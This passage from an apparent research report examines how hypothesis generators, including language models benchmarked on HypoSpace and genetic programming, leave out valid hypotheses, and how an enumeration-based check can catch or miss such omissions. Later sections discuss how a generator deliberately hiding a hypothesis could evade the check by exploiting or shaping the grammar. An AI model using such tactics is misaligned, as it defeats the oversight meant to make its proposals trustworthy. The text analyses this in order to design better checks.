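Suppose the chance of harm is 2% under the proposals. It is 2.1% under an omitted group with a tenth of their weight, and 90% under another with a hundredth of their weight. Adding the heavier group moves the overall estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points. Adding the lighter one moves it by 0.87 points, almost 100 times as much, so a report sorted by score alone would list the less important omission first. The program should also calculate the combined effect of adding all the omitted groups.

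### How a prior can bury an omission

A hypothesis can be on the list, fit the data well and still rank too low for anyone to notice it. In *Optimal inflationary potentials*, Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) used ESR to study inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion in the early universe. Each hypothesis was a formula for the energy of the field that drove the expansion, and the data consisted of only three numbers. The top-ranked formula was a tower of exponentials, e^(−e^(e^(e^φ))), which doesn't resemble any inflation model that physicists had proposed.

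Starobinsky inflation, a well-known model, fits almost exactly as well as the winner, a tower of exponentials. Its misfit is −12.63 against −12.65 (only the difference matters). But its function has a complexity penalty of 17.51 nats against 6.59, and it also has a parameter. With one of the study's two sets of operators, it ranked 1,272nd. The gap of 11.6 nats, nearly all from complexity, made it about 110,000 times less probable than the winner.

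Part of that penalty comes from the notation. Sousa and colleagues point out that the Starobinsky model can also be written as a modified theory of gravity with one extra term, which is arguably simpler. The choice of operators has a similar effect, since tanh(φ) has two nodes if the grammar includes tanh and 13 if it has to be built from exponentials. Whoever chooses the operators can therefore push a hypothesis far down the ranking without removing it from the list.

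Changing the prior can raise a hypothesis's rank. In the 2023 study of priors, Bartlett and colleagues replaced k log n with a simple language model that counts how often each operator appears inside another in 161 scientific equations. On the same supernova data, with each formula's fit unchanged, the formulas containing x^x dropped out of the top four and the standard law rose from 37th to 4th. But the new prior did worse when the true formula was √x, often ranking it third, while the original description length always ranked it first.

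A prior based on published equations is particularly risky for the check because it would score unfamiliar forms lower, and a generator trained on the same literature already tends to omit them. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, notes that the researchers tested this prior only on a limited list of formulas and that more experiments are needed to confirm its benefits.

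A partial remedy is to store the misfit, function penalty and parameter penalty separately. As Bartlett and colleagues note, the program can then reweight the list without fitting anything again. It can rank the list under several priors and report any variant that passes the threshold under at least one, along with the priors under which it passes. Someone other than the generator should choose the priors before seeing the scores.

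### Will false alarms swamp the reviewers?

Using several priors and a loose threshold makes the report longer, so reviewers may not read it. A reviewer who receives 38 alerts about a law that is probably correct may ignore the next report, even if it contains an alert that matters. The problem would be worse on data like the galaxy measurements, where thousands of formulas fit fairly well.

Grouping can shorten the report considerably because the number of alerts depends on how many different answers the formulas give, not on how many formulas there are. Suppose the generator proposed the standard law and the reviewer needs the expansion rate at z = 0.5 to within 5%. None of the four leading formulas in the table would trigger an alert. If the reviewer needed the rate at z = 2 instead, the four would trigger three alerts, for predictions of 165, 270 and 380. The other variants above the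 threshold might add more groups.

Grouping also helps with the four equivalent causal graphs for the stress and sleep survey, which no threshold can separate. A reviewer with the original proposal would need only one alert that two equally good graphs predict no effect from treating poor sleep.

No published study appears to measure how many alerts such a system would produce, or how many of them reviewers would wrongly dismiss. Grouping also does not shorten the report when many plausible variants give different answers. Those alerts are still valid, because the data do not determine which answer is right. The reviewer can then use the groups to choose a new measurement. For the expansion formulas, a measurement at a redshift near 2 would separate predictions that the existing data cannot separate.

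## How many valid hypotheses generators leave out

The value of the check depends on how many valid hypotheses generators leave out. Researchers can measure this only where a program can list every valid hypothesis, because otherwise they don't know the total. Chen and colleagues measured it for language models with HypoSpace, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Kronberger and colleagues made a similar measurement for genetic programming, an evolutionary method of searching for formulas.

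### Three tasks with complete lists

In HypoSpace's causal task, a language model receives the results of experiments that each disturb one variable and record which others change. A graph is valid if, for every experiment, following the arrows from the disturbed variable leads to exactly the variables that changed. If there are three variables and disturbing A changes B and C, five graphs are valid. If a second experiment shows that disturbing B changes C but not A, only two remain: A→B→C, and the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C. These sets of graphs are not Markov equivalence classes, because the data come from interventions.

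In the second task, the model gets a top view of a grid and proposes stacks of blocks that could produce that view. Every block must rest on the ground or on another block. The view shows which squares are occupied but not how high the stacks are, so three occupied squares with stacks of up to three blocks allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures. In the third, the model proposes Boolean expressions, built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not", that predict a trait in the offspring from the traits of the two parents.

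In each task, a program tests every proposal against the observations, so no person or language model needs to judge them. The program also removes duplicates. Two graphs count as the same if they have the same arrows, and two block structures if they fill the same positions. The program converts Boolean expressions to a canonical form, so two expressions count as the same if they differ only in order, repetition or the grouping of identical operators.

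### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

Chen and colleagues report three measures:

- **Validity** is the share of proposals that fit all the observations.
- **Uniqueness** is the share of proposals that differ from every earlier one, whether or not they are valid.
- **Recovery rate** is the share of all valid hypotheses on the list that the model proposed at least once.

Suppose the list has ten valid hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals. Two are wrong, five are valid and new, and three repeat valid ones. Validity is 80%, uniqueness is 70%, and the recovery rate is 50%. A test of accuracy would measure only validity. In most of the experiments, the number of proposals equals the number of valid hypotheses, so a perfect generator would score 100% on all three measures.

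Every valid hypothesis in HypoSpace fits the observations perfectly, so if they all have the same prior probability, the recovery rate equals m, the share of posterior probability that the proposals hold. A generator that recovers 70% then leaves room for an error of up to 30 percentage points. If simple hypotheses should have higher prior probability and the generator mostly omits complicated ones, m is higher than the recovery rate.

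### Why repeated sampling is slow

Suppose a generator draws N hypotheses independently from a list of M, and hypothesis i has probability pᵢ of coming up on each draw. The chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − pᵢ)^N. The expected recovery rate is therefore

(1/M) × [the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all M hypotheses].

Recovery is highest when every hypothesis is equally likely. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N, which is 63.3% for 160 draws from 160 hypotheses. Even an unbiased generator therefore misses more than a third of the list, because many draws repeat earlier ones. If the number of draws equals the number of hypotheses, recovery approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as the list grows.

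Most generators produce some hypotheses far more often than others. If a generator spends 90% of its draws on ten hypotheses and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 150, it soon finds those ten, but each of the others comes up only once in 1,500 draws on average.

| Draws | Expected recovery, all equally likely | Expected recovery, ten favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 63% | 16% |
| 480 | 95% | 32% |
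| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 68% |

Reaching 90% takes about 370 draws in the first case and about 3,360 in the second. Every draw from the second generator can be valid, so the problem would not show up in its accuracy. Researchers call this concentration on a few answers *mode collapse*.

### What the language models recovered

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 at three levels of difficulty. The first five in the table are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The figures are averages for the hardest level of each task.

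| Model | Recovery, causal graphs | Recovery, blocks | Recovery, Boolean | Validity, Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% | 52.2% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 66.6% |

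On the Boolean task, the two models with the highest validity have the lowest recovery. GPT-4o's proposals fit the observations slightly more often than GPT-5's, but GPT-5 recovered more than three times as many hypotheses. Choosing between them by validity alone would favour GPT-4o, even though it leaves out more hypotheses.

The three best models recovered nearly every causal graph and block structure at these sizes, but they did much worse in a test with 160 valid causal graphs. GPT-5 recovered 71.2% of them (missing about 46), Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4% (missing about 44) and Grok-4 57.7% (missing about 68). Every graph they proposed in that test was valid.

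Whether those figures are good or bad depends on whether the models could see their earlier answers. If they could not, none of them could average more than 63%. Chen and colleagues describe the samples as independent, but they define each task so that the model's inputs include the earlier proposals. The results also indicate that the models had this history. Grok-4 recovered 99.8% of the 27 block structures in 27 attempts, whereas independent draws would average 64% at best and would have about a one in 40 billion chance of finding all 27.

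A generator that can see its earlier answers can avoid repeating them, so its proposals should have no repeats. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made some use of the history, since they beat the best possible result without it, but more than a quarter of their proposals were repeats. Grok-4 did worse than a generator that picked valid graphs at random without tracking its earlier picks.

Repetition explains the whole shortfall in that test, but only part of it on the Boolean task. Of every 100 proposals GPT-5 made at the hardest Boolean level, about 35 were invalid, 17 repeated earlier valid ones, and 48 were valid and new. Keeping better track of past answers would reduce the repeats, but not the invalid proposals, which don't fit the observations.

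HypoSpace also includes a case study based on yeast genes, in which the best models recovered every valid hypothesis. The recovery rates are all multiples of one seventh, so the list probably had seven entries, although the paper's introduction mentions more than 100. Recovering all seven is consistent with the good results on the easier tasks, but it is weak evidence that a model would cover a long list, even though the data came from real biology.

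### Which hypotheses are missing

At the hardest Boolean level, Chen and colleagues found that models omitted longer expressions more often than shorter ones. None of the seven models recovered any valid expressions with four or five operators, while GPT-5 recovered 68% of those with up to three. Judging by the published rates, the longer expressions make up about 30% of the list. Up to 4% of a model's valid proposals had four or five operators, but these presumably became shorter expressions in canonical form.

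Some models showed the same bias toward simplicity in the causal task. Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the six-variable graphs with up to three arrows and 36% of those with more. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 96% and 66%. GPT-5 recovered almost all the graphs in both groups, so models don't inevitably favor simple graphs at this size.

These results support the expectation that accidental gaps cluster among complicated hypotheses. They do not show what pattern deliberate omission would leave, because no experiment in HypoSpace gives a model a reason to hide a hypothesis.

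In a follow-up test, Chen and colleagues gave three models a Boolean problem with one observation and 40 valid expressions, and asked them to explain their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok-4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. The models mostly started with short expressions and stopped before they explored the longer ones, which made up most of the 40. A search for key phrases in the explanations classified Gemini and Grok-4 as stopping because they had enough hypotheses, and GPT-4o as stopping because it had listed them all, although it had missed 31. A generator's statement that its list is complete is therefore poor evidence that nothing is missing.

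However, many of these omissions would not change any prediction about offspring. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and the observation fixes the output for one of them. The other three outputs can each be yes or no, so the 40 expressions can make at most 2³ = 8 different sets of predictions. A generator could recover only eight expressions, a rate of 20%, and still cover every possible set of predictions.

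The gap arises because the canonical form keeps many logically equivalent expressions separate. For example, the benchmark's rules do not merge "x" and "x and (x or y)", which always have the same value. Chen and colleagues want to count different mechanisms, and two mechanisms with the same output can respond differently if someone alters one of their parts. But if the estimator only has to predict offspring, the Boolean recovery rates overstate the harm of leaving hypotheses out. Grouping hypotheses by answer, as the check does before reporting, would correct this.

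### Sampling more, or differently

If a generator misses hypotheses because it samples too narrowly, it may be possible to change the sampling instead of building a separate check. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this: changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words; allowing three times as many samples; and asking for hypotheses at each level of complexity in turn, which they call stratified decoding. In their abstract, they single out stratified decoding and say that it partially mitigates the collapse.

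The formula for expected recovery shows why drawing more samples and raising the temperature have limited promise. Tripling the draws of the generator with ten favourites raises its recovery only from 16% to 32%. A higher temperature can flatten the probabilities, but it also makes mistakes more likely, and an invalid proposal recovers nothing. Sampling also costs money. GPT-5's nine runs, one for each task and level of difficulty, cost about $93, while an ordinary program can list sets of this size for almost nothing.

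Asking for hypotheses at each level of complexity separately directly addresses the bias towards short expressions. But in the test of this remedy, the baseline recovered no complex hypotheses, so finding even one would count as an improvement. The method also works only if the user knows which kind of hypothesis the model neglects. For example, asking for causal chains of every length would not correct a model that always puts stress first in the chain. Dividing the grammar in more ways would help with such cases, but it would gradually turn the prompt into an enumeration.

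Asking for variety can even reduce coverage. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a model proposed four hypotheses about which concept a fact belonged to, and each hypothesis was used to retrieve 200 candidates. Random sampling retrieved the right concept for 73.5% of the facts, compared with 66.4% for a prompt that asked for diversity and 68.2% for one that assigned a different aspect to each hypothesis. With these prompts, the candidate lists overlapped less, but each hypothesis was also less accurate. The task is quite different from finding causal graphs, but the same trade-off could arise wherever a prompt pushes a model away from its best guesses.

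Search methods that select for quality as well as variety may avoid this. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) tests one such method, EvoDiverse, on discovering equations with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. EvoDiverse produced more accurate and more diverse equations than two other methods based on language models. But the paper measures how much the equations differ from one another, not how many of the good ones EvoDiverse found, and a very diverse set can still omit a large group of good equations.

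Training may matter more than prompting. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) tested small neural networks on placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Coverage of the valid solutions was 87.5% when each training example had one solution, 93.5% when two were allowed, and 97.9% when all were allowed. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) found that deterministic networks covered a smaller share of the valid solutions as the number of solutions increased, while a network with a random element kept finding more as the number of samples rose from one to 20. These are specialised puzzle solvers, and the first method needs known solutions for training. It is not known whether a language model trained this way on small enumerable problems would also cover the solutions to larger ones.

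### Newer models and open-ended science

Nobody appears to have published HypoSpace results for models released in 2026. The newest model in the original test is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the recovery rates probably understate what current models can do. A developer who needs an estimate for a current generator can run the benchmark on it instead of relying on these rates.

Repetition still appears in recent work. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a language-model system proposed 240 hypotheses that the researchers could check against machine learning benchmark data. Only 93 were distinct, and 68 of those were true. The study does not report how many true hypotheses the system could have proposed, so it does not show what share of them the system found.

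New benchmarks also show how such measurements can mislead. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) compares how often a model gives its most common answer with how often the most common answer would come up by chance. If a puzzle has two solutions and an unbiased generator answers 32 times, the more common solution takes about 57% of the answers on average, so comparing against 50% would make the generator look biased. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) introduces a benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model finds. Its lists of solutions need not be complete, so a model that finds every solution on a list may still have missed valid ones.

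It is harder to measure what a generator left out in open-ended science, where no complete list of valid hypotheses exists. *Before the Action* (2026) instead scores the breadth of a set of hypotheses against written criteria, because a good hypothesis may be absent from the reference answers. This score can be used to compare two generators, but not to calculate the share of valid hypotheses that either one missed. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure real scientific discovery. A model's recovery rate on six-variable graphs would not show whether it can think of most explanations for a disease.

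### Omissions in genetic programming

Like language models, *genetic programming* leaves out good hypotheses. It starts with a population of random formulas, keeps the better ones, and makes new formulas by swapping parts between them and changing parts at random. Kronberger and colleagues tested it on the data about rough pipes and galaxies, for which they had already listed and fitted every formula of up to 12 nodes. They adapted a simple program called TinyGP and ran it 50 times in each setting. When formulas were limited to 10 or 12 nodes, each run could try up to 25,000 of them.

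| Data and size limit | Best on the complete list | Best of 50 runs | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes, 10 nodes (error) | 0.00270 | 0.00480 | 0.00756 |
| Pipes, 12 nodes (error) | 0.00146 | 0.00201 | 0.00539 |
| Galaxies, 10 nodes (log-likelihood) | 1,002.34 | 1,000.66 | 999.23 |
| Galaxies, 12 nodes (log-likelihood) | 1,013.24 | 1,001.65 | 999.44 |

Lower scores are better for the pipe data, and higher scores are better for the galaxy data. No genetic programming run found the best formula in any of the four settings. On the galaxy data with up to 12 nodes, the data are about 100,000 times as probable under the best listed formula as under the best one that genetic programming found. None of the 50 runs found any of the roughly 100 formulas with a log-likelihood above 1,005.

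Much of the search effort went into repeats. On the pipe data, 60 to 80% of the formulas in each generation looked different from one another, but only 20 to 40% were distinct after Kronberger and colleagues simplified them with equality graphs. About half were longer ways of writing a single constant. Over a whole run, only 10 to 20% of the formulas visited were unique, and on the galaxy data about 10% were.

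At 25,000 formulas per run, 10 to 20% is 2,500 to 5,000 different formulas, or roughly 3 to 6% of the ten-node list. If each run had chosen that many at random, the 50 runs together would have had about an 80 to 96% chance of including the best formula. A small budget therefore probably doesn't fully explain why they failed to find it. The search may sample other parts of the list more often, or it may have visited the best formula and fitted its parameters badly.

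Kronberger and colleagues also compared genetic programming with a random search that picks formulas from the list without repetition. Genetic programming had to visit about 600 formulas to find a pipe formula with an error below 0.02 in half the runs, while random search had to visit about 100. Overall, genetic programming needed roughly ten times as many formulas as random search to reach the same success rate.

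This comparison doesn't count the computation used for fitting. The random search used results from the thorough fitting done for the complete list, while TinyGP made one ten-step attempt to fit each formula. When Kronberger and colleagues counted every evaluation made during fitting, genetic programming was much faster. The random search also needs a list without duplicates, which someone has to build first. Genetic programming can therefore be a sensible way to find a decent formula quickly, though it doesn't reliably find all the good ones.

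TinyGP is also much simpler than the programs researchers normally use. To see whether this explained the result, Kronberger and colleagues repeated the pipe experiment with Operon, a state-of-the-art program. Its best errors were 0.00286 with 10 nodes and 0.00168 with 12, closer to the best possible errors than TinyGP's but still above them. Its share of unique formulas was similarly low.

Low size limits may put genetic programming at a disadvantage, because it can pass through long formulas on the way to good short ones. With a limit of 20 nodes and a larger population, both programs found pipe formulas that fit better than any on the 12-node list. Some of their longer formulas simplified to good ones with 12 nodes or fewer, but none simplified to the best formula of that length. On the galaxy data, TinyGP's best result with 20 nodes was a log-likelihood of 1,007.08, which is worse than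 that of the best formula with 12. Kronberger and colleagues leave open whether the same amount of repetition occurs with several input variables or with limits of up to 100 nodes, and whether preventing it would improve the search.

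## What the grammar cannot express

Recovery rates for language models and genetic programming measure how much of a complete list of hypotheses a generator found. The list is complete only for its grammar and size limit, so the rates do not count good hypotheses that the grammar cannot express. The program that checks for omissions cannot list, score or report these hypotheses either, so a generator that covers the whole list can still leave them out.

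A clean result can then make a user too confident. Suppose a user starts by giving a 70% chance that the true hypothesis is among the proposals, 20% that it is on the list but unproposed, and 10% that the grammar cannot express it. The program finds that every unproposed hypothesis on the list fits the data badly, which eliminates the second possibility. If the data do not favour either remaining possibility, their probabilities rise to 87.5% and 12.5%. The user should now trust the proposals more, but should also think it more likely that the grammar is too narrow. A user who treated the clean result as proof that nothing is missing would instead raise the 70% to 100%.

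The program's value for m, the share of posterior probability on the proposals, has the same weakness because the program makes the weights of the listed hypotheses add up to one, ignoring any hypotheses outside the list. If the proposals have all the listed weight, the program reports m = 1. But if hypotheses the grammar cannot express should have 30% of the full posterior, the true value is 0.7, and the answer can be wrong by up to 30 percentage points.

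### Two lamps and a hidden coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, U, and two lamps respond to it. With probability 0.9, lamp X turns on for heads and off for tails; otherwise it does the opposite. Lamp Y follows the same rule independently, and neither lamp affects the other. An observer who sees the lamps but not the coin wants to know how often Y would be on if someone forced X on with a switch.

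When the observer sees X on, the coin shows heads with probability 0.9, so

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose a hidden fair coin turns X and Y on or off together. Forcing X on does not affect the coin, so Y would still be on only half the time. If the grammar allows only DAGs on X and Y, the complete list has three members: X causes Y, Y causes X, and no causal link between them. None of these includes the coin as a common cause.

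| Graph | Fits the observations | Y on when X is forced on | X on when Y is forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y | Yes | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Y→X | Yes | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| No arrow | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X←U→Y (the truth) | Not on the list | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two graphs are Markov equivalent, and either can reproduce any pattern of two lamps exactly. If the generator proposed only X→Y, the check would report Y→X, and the estimator would lower its answer from 0.82 to 0.66, the average over the two graphs. This is still 16 percentage points too high, but the check cannot improve the answer further because the average already includes every graph that fits.

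Changing the weights would not solve the problem. If X→Y has weight w and Y→X has weight 1 − w, the answers to the two questions about forcing a lamp on are 0.5 + 0.32w and 0.5 + 0.32(1 − w). These add up to 1.32 whatever w is, while the true answers add up to 1.

Scoring the graphs moves the answer further from the truth. Without scoring, the average of all three would be 0.61. Only the graph with no arrow gives the correct answer to both questions, but it implies that the lamps are unrelated. After 100 observations, the data are typically about four billion times as probable under either of the other graphs, so the graph with no arrow gets almost no weight and the average rises to 0.66.

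Statisticians call a setting *M-closed* if the true model is on the list and *M-open* if it is not. As data accumulate in an M-open setting, the weights normally concentrate on the listed models that predict the data best. The lamp example shows that the distinction can depend on the question. X→Y predicts further observations as well as the truth does, but the only listed graph that correctly predicts the effects of both switches is the one with no arrow, which the observations rule out. Because two of the listed graphs fit the observations perfectly, no test of fit on those observations could reveal the problem.

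### Where omissions can go

The coin is a hidden common cause, but a grammar can exclude hypotheses in other ways, most simply by having no name for a variable. The pump engineer's log, for example, does not record voltage. Suppose people run air conditioners on hot days, which lowers the supply voltage and makes the pump fail. The rule "hot" fits the log and will keep working as long as nothing changes, but the engineer cannot ask whether a voltage regulator would help, because the grammar has no word for voltage. Voltage lies on the path from heat to failure, so omitting it leaves "hot" incomplete but not wrong. Omitting the coin is worse because it is a common cause, and without it both well-fitting graphs are wrong.

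A grammar that lacks an operator can also exclude good formulas. In their study of inflation, Sousa and colleagues used two sets of operators: Set A, which includes sine, and Set B, which omits sine but allows any power. With Set A, the third-best formula was e^(1/sin(√φ)), with a description length of −4.35. That score would have ranked fourth with Set B, but the formula is not on that list because no combination of exponentials, logarithms and powers, however long, can reproduce a sine.

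The choice of operators also affected the prior that Sousa and colleagues used to rank the formulas. They trained it on published inflation models, but had to drop the models that each set could not express, which left 45 for Set A and 58 for Set B. The training data for Set B therefore included no models that use sine. Even if someone later added sine to the grammar, the prior would not reflect how published models use it until it was retrained.

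A size limit excludes hypotheses that the grammar could express with more nodes. The Starobinsky model ranked 1,272nd with Set B but has no rank with Set A. The paper's tables give it nine nodes, and the search with Set A stopped at eight. Its description length is 5.57 in both cases. The hyperbolic tangent, which needs 13 nodes when the grammar has no operator for it, is too long for either search. A user who sees a formula ranked 1,272nd may decide to look at it again, but nothing in the results would prompt them to consider one that is missing.

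Some theories are missing because of their kind, rather than their length or parts. Every formula in that study describes a single field whose energy changes slowly, so no choice of operators would add models with several fields or theories in which the universe bounced instead of inflating. Sousa and colleagues also could not score a family of models called α-attractors, because other physicists have argued that these models' predictions do not depend on the shape of the energy formula.

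Jahn and colleagues name two assumptions built into every causal DAG and point out that both can fail in practice. The first, *causal sufficiency*, is that no unobserved variable is a common cause of variables in the graph. The second, acyclicity, rules out feedback.

In the survey of stress and sleep, there may be feedback, with stress disturbing sleep and poor sleep increasing stress. Treating either would then improve both. A DAG cannot represent this, because it can contain a path from stress to sleep or from sleep to stress, but not both. If a clinic asks for the probability that each treatment would also help with the other problem, the answer will be zero however the DAGs in the list are weighted.

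### Variables with the wrong meaning

Sometimes the grammar has a term for the relevant quantity, but the term combines things that have different effects. Casini, Moneta and Capasso's *Variable Definition and Independent Components* discusses an example from earlier work by Spirtes and Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which in the example causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which prevents it. Suppose ten extra units of LDL add two percentage points to a person's risk, and ten extra units of HDL subtract two. A diet that adds ten units to the total could then raise the risk by two points, lower it by two, or change it by any amount in between.

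*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, so a larger study of total cholesterol would not remove it. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes how the problem might look to a researcher. Some studies that change people's diets find that cholesterol increases heart disease, and others find the opposite. The conflict disappears once the researcher treats LDL and HDL as separate variables.

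A variable that is too coarse can also make a causal search return the wrong graph. Casini and colleagues add two diseases to the example, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL, and assume that the two lipoproteins are independent. A researcher who measures only total cholesterol and the two diseases might expect to find

disease 1 ← total cholesterol → disease 2.

In the data, however, the diseases are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same total. If a patient with a given total does not have disease 1, their HDL is probably low. Their LDL must then be high, which makes disease 2 more likely. This is the pattern that a v-structure produces, so a standard algorithm returns

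disease 1 → total cholesterol ← disease 2,

in which the diseases cause the cholesterol.

The check would make this mistake look well supported. Three variables allow 25 DAGs, and with enough data a program that scored all of them would rank the v-structure first, even though both of its arrows point the wrong way. The v-structure is the only member of its Markov equivalence class, so no other DAG would tie with it. Readers would therefore get no warning like the one in the lamp example, where the tie between X→Y and Y→X indicates that the data do not settle the direction of the arrow.

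Casini and colleagues also show that whether a variable is too coarse depends on the other variables in the graph. Suppose eating dairy products raises LDL but not HDL. Total cholesterol works in a graph with dairy consumption alone, but it becomes misleading when the researcher adds disease 1. Reviewers therefore cannot approve variables one at a time. They also cannot detect the problem from the conditional independences in the data alone. The same problem can affect economic totals such as gross domestic product, because statistical agencies often publish only the totals.

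A variable's name can also be wrong. Suppose the column labelled "infections" in the hospital records actually counts positive tests. If a hospital doubles its testing, it might record 35 infections instead of 20 even though no more patients fell ill. Under all 36 programs in the hospital template, the increase would come from the hospital, its workload or chance.

### Who controls the language

A generator that names the variables can leave out hypotheses even if it supplies every graph on those variables. In the design that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, the generator directs attention to relevant features of the world and makes causal claims about them, so it has at least some influence over which variables the estimator considers. If it supplies "total cholesterol" instead of LDL and HDL, it excludes every hypothesis that treats LDL and HDL separately. A program that lists every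 graph on the generator's variables would not detect this omission.

Fornasiere and colleagues expect natural language to keep the variables meaningful, because the same words recur in many contexts. That should make it harder for a generator to give a word a private meaning, but it does less to prevent a variable from being too coarse. People use "total cholesterol" the same way in thousands of texts, yet it is a poor variable for predicting heart disease. A generator could choose it by accident because it is the common term. The HypoSpace results do not show how often language models choose overly coarse variables, because the benchmark fixes the variables and operators in advance.

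Having other people fix the grammar beforehand prevents the generator from shaping it, but the grammar then has their blind spots. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that scientists should justify their variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques, which it calls the "tyranny of availability". This is a sensible way to build a testable model, but a grammar built this way will tend to lack whatever nobody has measured. A generator trained on the same science may lack it too, so the check can be weakest for the hypotheses the generator is most likely to miss.

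One compromise is to let the generator add variables and operators but never remove any. Additions can still cause omissions because they make the list grow faster with formula length. Set A in the inflation study has 13 symbols and Set B has ten. Sousa and colleagues note that the larger set greatly limits the length of formula they can reach, which is why the list omits the Starobinsky model. With a fixed computing budget, a generator could exclude a long hypothesis by adding enough symbols to force a lower size limit. People would need to reject such additions or pay for more computation.

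A generator that left hypotheses out on purpose would have the most influence if it could choose the grammar. Even with a fixed grammar, it could exploit gaps it knew about. It could propose every good hypothesis on the list, pass the check, and still leave out one the grammar cannot express. Its record would then match that of a generator with no such aim, so even a long history of checks would not reveal the aim.

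### Unconceived alternatives

John Stuart Mill warned that even when a hypothesis accounts for all the known facts, many others may do so equally well, including some that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem raised a related problem with experiments meant to decide between two theories of light. In geometry, disproving one of two contradictory theorems proves the other. But showing that light is not a stream of particles does not prove that it is a wave, because it might be something else. Enumerating the hypotheses in a grammar lets us reason as in geometry, so that if all but one fail, the last must be true, provided the true hypothesis is on the list.

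The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he illustrates it with the succession from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. At each stage, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet thought of. He concludes that our best current theories probably have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has conceived.

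His argument requires only rival theories that the present evidence supports about equally well, not rivals that no evidence could ever separate. He also dismisses rivals that anyone can construct from any theory, such as the claim that the world obeys the theory only when somebody is looking. He thinks they raise a general doubt about all knowledge, not a particular problem for science.

One reply is to ask for an actual rival, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher did when he wrote, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". The check does what Kitcher asks for hypotheses within the grammar, because it produces a particular formula or graph with a score. For hypotheses outside the grammar, a user who follows Kitcher would keep trusting the proposals until somebody produced a rival. That is reasonable for a scientist who can revise a theory later, but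 risky for a guardrail used to decide whether an action is safe.

Other replies question whether the history supports such a broad conclusion. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers the objection that individual scientists can fail to think of an alternative without science as a whole failing. He finds two answers to this objection inadequate, and argues that Kyle Stanford has not provided evidence that today's accepted theories are likely to have plausible unconceived rivals. The difference between individuals and communities is a reason to have several independent groups contribute to the grammar used in the check, because one team's grammar can easily be narrower than what the field has thought of.

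How long people have searched matters too. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the likelihood of an equally well-supported rival depends on social and historical factors, including the structure of the scientific community and the age of the theory. He supports this partly with a probabilistic analysis of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In general, failing to find something is evidence against it only if the search had some chance of finding it. The check cannot find a hypothesis that the grammar cannot express, so its failure to find one is no evidence against one. Decades of unsuccessful searching by scientists who were free to use other languages would be better evidence against such a hypothesis.

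In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) accepts that unconceived alternatives exist but denies that they defeat scientific realism, the view that our best theories are roughly true even about things we cannot observe. He would believe only certain parts of a theory, especially those supported by causal knowledge detailed enough to let people manipulate things systematically. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but all believed in negative charge, and experiments that manipulated charged things supported that belief.

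The observer has plenty of evidence that the lamps tend to agree, but has never operated the switch. Under this standard, the observer could reasonably predict further observations and suspend judgement about what happens when somebody forces X on. But whether an action would cause harm is a question about an intervention. A guardrail that suspended judgement on all such questions would be of little use, so it would need evidence from experiments.

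These replies also address a different problem from the one a narrow grammar creates. Kyle Stanford is concerned with theories that nobody has thought of, whereas the hypotheses missing from the examples here are mostly familiar. Statisticians have known about hidden common causes for generations, and doctors routinely measure LDL and HDL separately. Even if scientists are good at conceiving of alternatives, a grammar can still leave out the ones they already know. Familiar hypotheses are easier to restore, though, because somebody can name them.

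### Can people see what a grammar excludes?

People can at least inspect a declared grammar for gaps. When a language model proposes theories in ordinary prose, there is no document listing the ideas it tends to leave out. The rules for DAGs fit into two sentences, and anyone who knows about feedback can see that the rules exclude it. For formulas, a program can test whether the grammar can express a hypothesis by trying to write it with the available operators and counting the nodes.

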